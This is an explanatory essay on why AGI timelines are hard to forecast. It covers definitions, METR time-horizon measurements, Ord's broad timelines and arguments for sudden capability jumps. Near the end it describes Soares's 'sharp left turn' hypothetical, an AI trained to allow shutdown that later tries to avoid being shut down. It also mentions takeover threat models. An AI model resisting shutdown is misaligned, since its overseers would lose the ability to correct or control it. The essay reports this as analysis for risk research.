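# Why the arrival of AGI is hard to predict, and the arguments for sudden jumps in AI capability

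## What AGI forecasts predict, and what counts as a sudden jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". A timeline is an estimate of when such a milestone will arrive, and the takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Timelines and takeoffs are separate. Someone can expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a few weeks later, or AGI in 2028 and then twenty years of slow improvement.

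Current estimates of when AGI will arrive differ widely, partly because people mean different things by the term. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". According to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the investor Nathan Benaich predicted AGI for 2027 a month later in the yearly *State of AI Report*, without defining it. The experts surveyed in June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median date of 2050.

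### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, which almost nobody noticed. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, cites his definition, which required systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a group of AI researchers chose the same term in 2002 for the title of a book, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. They learned of Gubrud's article about three years after choosing the title.

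OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the systems also had to be able to earn early investors around $100 billion, according to a report relayed by The Decoder, a technology news site. Huxiu reports that the two companies have since replaced the contract's AGI clause with a fixed term.

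In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and each ability counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories.

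A system could meet either of these definitions and fail the other. Suppose an AI is perfect in nine of the ten abilities but cannot form lasting memories. It scores 90% and is not AGI by the psychological standard, yet it might still outperform people at most paid work if it can use written notes instead. An AI that scores 100% matches a well-educated adult, but it may fall well short of OpenAI's standard, because most well-educated adults cannot design a chip or argue a tax case. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and say that their definition concerns human-level AI and not "economy-level AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, objects that this definition leaves unclear whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted. The paper also treats as an open question whether a test adapted from people measures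 the same property in a machine.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel uses a third standard. According to Lee's summary, AGI must beat the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

These differences became public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a reply to Brockman and Huang from the AGI Society, a research association, points out that neither had given a definition or named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The AI researchers whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagreed about whether such claims are late or premature. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago, with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained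 them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

### What forecasters extrapolate

Most of today's leading systems developed from large language models. To build one, developers train a network with a very large number of adjustable values to predict the next word in a vast body of text, changing the values after each error. Predicting well requires grammar and considerable knowledge about the world. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that this works best when it is clear what counts as a good answer, which is one reason models have improved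 so quickly at mathematics and programming.

The process has three inputs: data, algorithms (the methods of learning) and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run the models). Compute is the easiest to measure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, puts the training of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as many. Capability has generally risen with compute, so one way to forecast is to project future compute and guess what capabilities will result. The research group Epoch, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, estimated that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. That is about the same increase as from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4.

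Besides training models, developers now improve their performance by letting them compute for longer before answering and by building software around them (scaffolding) that lets them use tools and work through many steps as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that four drivers of progress were all still working in October 2026: initial training on text, reinforcement learning, longer computation and scaffolding.

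Other forecasters extrapolate from test results, such as rising scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Those scores depend on how the test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. METR's time horizon instead measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete at a given success rate. Huxiu puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 12 hours for a 50% success rate and 70 minutes for an 80% success rate.

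Small choices in the extrapolation move the date by years. As Hastings-Woodhouse recounts, METR found in 2025 that the time horizon had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to do month-long tasks by the end of the decade. Using only the trend over 2024 and 2025, when the doubling time was four months, the date would be 2027. Both estimates are based on METR's data, which covered only software tasks.

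### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster does not name a year but spreads probability over many years. Here is an invented example:

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 18% | 90% |
| after 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, though this forecaster gives it only an 18% chance. The median, the year when the running total reaches 50%, is 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to 2050.

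The median falls later than the mode because the forecast is skewed to the right, with a long tail of distant dates. AGI forecasts tend to have this shape because good luck can bring the date forward by a few years at most, while an unforeseen obstacle can push it back by decades. Limits on spending also lengthen the tail. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that developers probably cannot keep scaling up at the present rate beyond about 2030, when a single computing cluster might cost $1 trillion, so if AGI has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year starts to fall.

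Readers of *AI 2027* often missed the difference between a most likely year and a median. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians at that time as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people read the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures they imagined would go more slowly. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the whole difference as a delay, but the authors had moved their dates later by less than that.

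A model's output can differ from its makers' opinion. In April 2025, the two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that could replace human programmers, while Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for errors in the model. Some forecast dates are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and then asked for the year, assuming this happens. The 2050 median comes from the second question, and it is a forecast of when experts will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when AGI arrives.

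Differences in wording do not explain all of the spread in forecasts. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than the panel's. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expected AGI about two decades sooner than the panel did, so they and the panel must also disagree about how the technology will develop.

### Fast, discontinuous, or impossible to follow

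Much of that disagreement concerns the shape of progress, and people use "sudden" for at least three different things.

Fast progress is a lot of change in little calendar time, while discontinuous progress is a single step that lands far above the past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of such a step in years of earlier progress. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new system scores 100 points above the trend, the discontinuity is ten years. For a quantity that doubles every year, a ten-year jump would be a factor of about 1,000. Because this measure compares each step with the earlier trend, it doesn't depend on how steep the curve looks at a particular scale.

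Progress that people cannot follow is different from a discontinuity. Progress may be too fast for people to keep up with, or produce systems and results too complicated for anyone to check, without any sudden jump. Today's systems came from years of scaling up, and Hastings-Woodhouse observes that we do not understand how they work. A discontinuity can also be easy to understand once it has happened.

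On a chart of capability over time, steady progress is a straight line, with each year adding as much as the last. Fast but smooth progress is a line that bends upward. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, the intervals add up to 24 months, so in theory capability grows without limit within two years, though in practice something would run out first. Even so, the line has no gaps, and every system had a slightly weaker one before it. Stepped progress is a line that rises slowly, breaks off, and resumes much higher, with no system ever built at the levels in between.

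Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says gradual progress would leave time to test AIs slightly below human level and win governments' support, whereas a sudden jump would give little warning. But even a smooth curve can leave little time, since by the third doubling in the example above, people have three months to learn from the weaker system before one twice as capable replaces it.

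Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who re-examined the older arguments about AI risk, separated two claims that the phrase "hard takeoff" had blurred together. The first is sudden emergence, which the wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes as a jump *to* AGI, when an extremely capable system abruptly follows a run of mostly inconsequential ones. The second is an explosive aftermath, which is very rapid progress *from* AGI onward, whether or not AGI itself arrived suddenly. Either can happen without the other. A laboratory might reach human level suddenly by discovering a missing ingredient, but then have to wait for new chips and factories before each further gain. Or AI might gradually take over research work for a decade, with no surprises, until the automated researchers improve their successors faster than people ever did. A history of how often inventions have beaten their trends is mainly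 evidence about sudden emergence, and is much weaker evidence about what automated researchers could do.

Some researchers think nobody can predict to within a few years when AGI will arrive. Others expect capability to jump once AI passes a threshold. A third group expects AI systems that do AI research to compress years of progress into months. A fourth expects change to be gradual, or expects practical obstacles to hold it back. These groups disagree about how often technologies have jumped before, what could limit the speedup from AI doing AI research, whether AI was already speeding up its own development in 2026, how much to trust past forecasts, and whether people could follow what AI systems that do research are doing.

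## The view that nobody can date AGI to within a few years

Some researchers think that even the most skilled forecaster cannot use today's evidence to predict the arrival of AGI to within a few years. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, defends this view in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Ord thinks people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, with real probability on both the next few years and the second half of the century.

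Any date for AGI depends on what the forecaster counts as AGI, how much skill an AI needs to qualify, whether discoveries are still missing, and what governments and investors do in the meantime. The case for this view rests on these uncertainties, which better forecasting technique would do little to reduce, rather than on past forecasters' mistakes.

### A target without a sharp edge

In his Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it and plan for it, but as they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud. In the comparison, superintelligence is the clear air above the cloud. The concept of AGI is useful while AGI is far off but works badly once it is near, and Ord thinks the air is already "getting a bit misty".

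This vagueness can change a forecast by years. Ord cares about the point at which AI changes civilisation, such as when it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. AI might double that rate long before employers reorganise enough to do without half their workers, so two forecasters who agree on every technical fact could still name very different years if they chose different milestones.

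A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a precise definition, but someone then has to decide how much measured ability would satisfy it. The measure forecasters use most is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI systems, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow worker. Where METR has no reliable human times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

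An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling choices. In a slightly rearranged form, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which matches the pair of figures Huxiu gave for GPT-6 Astra.

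A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The AI's chance of success varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are closer to new hires or freelancers than to someone who already knows the project.

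The seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025 was based on models since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228, found about the same long-run figure, 196 days, but a faster recent trend. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the change came from the new task set, because the old one gave 165 days for models since 2023.

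By early 2026 the test was becoming too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

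In November, METR introduced much longer tasks and presented its new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 12 hours, less than a third of a working week.

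METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that hasn't been tested.

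The choice of curve also affects the estimate, sometimes in odd ways. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better scores on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which moved its 50% point to shorter tasks.

### From a time horizon to a date

Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 16 hours, the top of the range that METR's earlier tasks could measure. Suppose also that AGI, or some milestone on the way to it, requires a horizon of one working month (167 hours) or one working year (2,000 hours). The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait:

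| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if doubling takes 4 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

All four answers use the same starting point and assume perfectly steady growth, yet they range from about 14 to 49 months. If we start from November's 40-hour working week and use a doubling time of 3.6 months, the two thresholds are only about 7 and 20 months away.

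Small differences in the growth rate compound. METR's data give a doubling time of 89 or 196 days, depending on the starting year. Over three years, the faster rate would multiply the horizon by about 5,000 and the slower one by about 48. The rate might also change. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the working-year threshold would be 28 months away. If each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would be 21 months, and if each took 10% longer, it would be 38 months. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the models up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, but the rate could still change later.

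Nobody knows which row of the table to use. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's measurements to forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that they do not know what time horizon corresponds to this point, and that "it's even unclear whether any finite value would". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo had cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change moves the forecast date more than six months earlier.

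The project has since switched to a measure with a clearer endpoint, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In August, Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2 and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and puts the date at May 2028. But Kokotajlo thought it barely possible that the present uplift was as low as 1.04, which would push the date into 2030.

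Lifland and colleagues also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that all three gave similar dates. This is a fair point against the view that dating is hopeless, at least for a milestone as specific as automated coding. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for that milestone was just over three years wide, from January 2027 to April 2030. However, his two co-authors used the same model, and one reached 90% confidence only by 2050 and the other only by 2070. Within three months, the project had to revise its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment of Anthropic pointed to a speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance.

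A system with a long horizon on METR's tasks may still have a short one elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference equals 3.3 doublings, or between 13 and 23 months at the two rates in the table.

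Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a larger gap in data from inside the AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those AI could complete in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The METR figures are themselves estimated from a general index of benchmark scores, and Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies. Even so, anyone who thinks AGI must be able to handle messy, real research should expect it later than the benchmark trend suggests.

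Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on forecasts that count doublings in task length, because they assume that each doubling is about as hard as the last.

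### Discoveries and decisions outside the trend

Extrapolation also assumes that present methods will be enough. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, its date depends on when someone has it, and working out what the idea is would be much of the work of building AGI. Ord points out that large language models and transformers, the network design behind them, did not exist nine years before he wrote. No forecaster at the time could have extrapolated their progress.

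It is hard even to judge whether such an idea is missing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that getting a computer to play checkers like an expert is easier than giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The abilities that impress people are therefore a poor guide to how much work remains.

METR's November results are a current example. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The quality of a research direction may take years to become clear, so reinforcement learning has no quick result to reward. More training may close this gap in judgment, or a new method may be needed. Todd's finding that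 all the main drivers of progress were still working in October 2026 favours more training, though a driver can improve performance on checkable tasks without improving judgment as much.

Progress also needs chips, electricity and a lot of money, all of which depend on politics. Ord imagines that by 2035 an investment bubble may have burst and ruined today's leading companies. He also imagines that China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips, or that American export controls may have backfired by pushing China to build a stronger chip industry of its own. Nobody could predict these events from benchmark trends.

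Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. The AI Futures Project doesn't account for this in its dates. Its August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall forecast, one also has to guess how likely a slowdown is and how much it would change the odds. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Even someone who understood the technology perfectly would still have to predict the politics, which the forecasts themselves can affect. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates together with a call for an industry-wide pause, and if enough people believe the dates, a pause becomes more likely and the dates are less likely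 to be right.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that we should not expect doubt about when AGI will arrive to clear up as it gets close. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

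Yudkowsky argues that smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm also lets everybody know that everybody else knows about the fire, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. People will disagree about what the signs mean until an AGI is running, and each person will see others staying calm and stay calm too.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who were close to a breakthrough but did not know it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. These cases are hand-picked, and not everyone was surprised. The physicist Leo Szilard had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. But Yudkowsky's argument only requires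 that experts disagree shortly before the event, as Szilard and Fermi did.

The events of 2026 support much of this argument. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions. The AI Futures Project now expected AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a well-known podcast on AI, expected superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Many others remained sceptical, and Naam's critique came out about two weeks after METR's assessment. Jensen Huang's announcement in September had not ended the disagreement either.

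Yudkowsky's account of why people fail to react fits less well. He expected them to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but in November prominent researchers publicly named dates within a year or two and called for a pause. One piece of evidence also moved several forecasters in the same direction within days. It served as an alarm for only some people, and nobody will know whether it was a false alarm until AGI arrives or fails to.

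### What a broad forecast implies

In the Forethought essay, Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord gives two reasons for such a wide spread. The first is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that nearly all the equally informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are wrong. The second is that many of these experts have broad forecasts themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for an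 AI as good as top experts at virtually everything, but gave only a 27% chance that it would have arrived by then, and his 80% interval ended after 2050.

The argument from disagreement depends on the experts being equally well informed. People at the leading companies see models and internal data that outsiders do not, which is a reason to give their dates more weight, but their money and reputations also depend on rapid progress. It is hard to say how far these considerations cancel out, and a forecaster who isn't sure whom to trust will still end up with a broad forecast.

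Saying that nobody knows when AGI will arrive is very different from saying that it is a long way off, though people often hear the first claim as the second. Someone who says AGI is at least twenty years off is claiming to know that none of the faster routes will work. An uncertain forecast gives early arrival a higher probability than a confident forecast with the same median. A forecaster who was sure that AGI would come between 2034 and 2042 would give it no chance of arriving in the next five years. Ord, whose median of 2038 is in the middle of that range, gives it about a 1 in 5 chance.

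Ord compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only crude emergency measures would be left. He wants governments, universities and civil society to prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready then.

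Ord's advice to people who already work on AI risk is nearly the reverse. He suspects that some of them are betting on an early date rather than just hedging against it. If AI transforms the world in 2035 rather than 2028, there will be a different American president and perhaps different leading companies, so plans that depend on today's politics may be of little use. He also warns against statements that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happens in the next few years.

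Work that takes years to have an effect keeps more of its value than people tend to assume. A book takes about five years to go from first plan to real influence, and Ord forecasts a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then. If the book would be worthless in that case and fully useful otherwise, it keeps 80% of its expected value. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students, though Ord adds that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work on it more valuable today. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for these factors.

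## The view that capability will jump past a threshold

A forecaster with no idea when AGI will arrive can still have a view on how. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long expected AI to go from unimpressive to far beyond human level in a short time, with little warning from the systems that come just before. He debated this in a series of blog posts in late 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who defended a more gradual picture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the case for a fast transition in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave it a new form in 2022. Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

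These writers also take seriously the idea that AI will speed up AI research, but several of their arguments for a jump don't depend on it. They think a modest improvement could take an AI past a threshold, after which it could do far more. In Garfinkel's terms, these are arguments for sudden emergence.

In 2018 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts published a catalogue of arguments for sudden jumps in AI capability, with a reply to each. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that the debate had gone on for years without changing many minds, and that she didn't find any of the arguments "that compelling yet". In the catalogue, AI Impacts noted that jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress seemed rare in any technology, with about five confirmed cases at the time, and found no convincing reason to expect them more often near AGI. It still called the question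 open, because many people who had thought about it disagreed.

### Chimpanzees and humans

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans with chimpanzees. The two species' brains have the same main parts. Human brains are three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently, but they have no extra module for engineering, and their size increased gradually over the course of evolution. Yet only humans have been to the moon. Gradual changes to one basic design can therefore produce an enormous gap in ability, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the same can probably happen with AI.

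Yudkowsky used to be more cautious. In his 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that the comparison only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because a few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations to add up. His essay from the previous month, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, describes how they might have done so, through a series of steps that each made the next more likely, with none decisive on its own. Modelling other apes may have led to better self-modelling, which made language possible, which led to politics, which rewarded wit.

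In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky adds an argument based on the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%. Natural selection would then favour a smaller brain if extra thinking were of little use or extra neurons added little thinking. Hominid brains instead grew about fourfold as their design improved, so the better design must have made extra neurons more valuable. Yudkowsky concludes that greater intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware.

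This is good evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level, but it isn't evidence of a threshold. In the same paper, Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing that intelligence rose at a steady or slightly accelerating rate as selection accumulated. On his reading, the leap came in what people did with that intelligence.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for surviving and reproducing, not for physics or rocketry, and it is unclear that humans are disproportionately better at surviving and reproducing than earlier hominids were. If evolution had selected for human-like achievement all along, it would probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. AI companies do select for useful work, so we should expect them to build mediocre systems first.

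*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) argues that humans departed sharply from existing trends in how fast and how high animals can fly and how much they can carry. But humans did this with machines, thousands of generations after their brains reached modern size. That delay suggests that much of the gap between humans and other animals comes from culture, the ability to pool knowledge and build on it. An AI that has learned from the internet already has much of this benefit and can't gain it a second time.

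Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013. He suggested that people may have barely crossed the threshold, since talking is a poor way to share skills compared with copying them directly from one AI to another. He also recognised that the first step in sharing thought might bring most of the gain. In his example, a thousand minds that pool 1% of their thinking could outdo a hundred million that pool nothing. But if the hundred million also pooled 1%, they would have a million minds' worth of shared thinking, and a thousand minds that pooled everything might not outdo them. Against this, he pointed out that printing seems to have changed civilisation more than it should have if speech had already brought most of the gain. By 2025 he and Soares accepted that language and science might not act as thresholds for AI, which had some of both from the start.

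The comparison shows that a process can produce a huge gain it wasn't selecting for. How far that applies to AI depends on how directly developers train for the abilities that matter. AI Impacts' reply is strong for programming, which developers train for directly. But a language model learns much of what it knows by predicting text, and that part of training is more like evolution because it doesn't select directly for the abilities that matter.

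### One missing piece

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Evolution can't literally work this way, because every ancestor had to function without the last gear, but engineers often build most of a machine before any of it is useful. If intelligence needs several parts working together, and AI already has all but one, then adding the last part will make the others useful all at once.

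*If Anyone Builds It* suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as possible missing pieces. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories fits this suggestion.

One weak ability can hide several strong ones. Suppose a research project needs five abilities and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that is 95% reliable at four of them and 5% reliable at the fifth will complete about 4% of projects. Raise the fifth to 95%, and it completes 77%. However, the success rate rises in proportion to the fifth ability, so if that ability improves gradually, the success rate does too. A jump requires the missing ability to arrive nearly complete and the workarounds for its absence to be poor. An AI that keeps written notes, for example, already has part of what a better memory would give it.

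AI Impacts discusses a similar argument, which it calls "one algorithm". Some people suspect that intelligence is conceptually simple, because evolution found it relatively quickly, or because the mental moves needed to play the board game Go seem to cover much other thinking. If it is simple, a few discoveries might be enough to build it, and each would be a large step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and that large jumps are still rare. To support the one-algorithm argument, someone has to show that intelligence is simpler than those inventions and also that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. If deep learning is already the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which traditionally brings continuous progress.

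Yudkowsky thinks ideas can matter more than this record suggests. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he defines an insight as knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Mathematicians took generations to work out most of the uses of calculus. A missing insight in AI might have its effects sooner, because a company could train a new model with it and release it within months.

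### General skill and the sharp left turn

Soares predicts that at some point an AI will start to work very well in areas far outside its training, but its alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intended) will fail to carry over. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

Soares argues that very different tasks teach some of the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same laws of arithmetic apply to apples and to money. Training on many tasks therefore pushes a system towards general skill from many directions at once, and Soares compares this skill to a well that the system slides into. A system with this skill could master physics or bioengineering without special training, just as humans reached the moon without having evolved for rocketry. He argues that no comparable structure pulls the system's goals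 towards those its developers chose. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The training seems to work, but once the AI becomes generally capable, it starts trying to avoid being shut down.

The claim about goals is a separate dispute. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Only the first half of the argument bears on sudden progress. That half doesn't require an AI to improve itself, since humans far outdo other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

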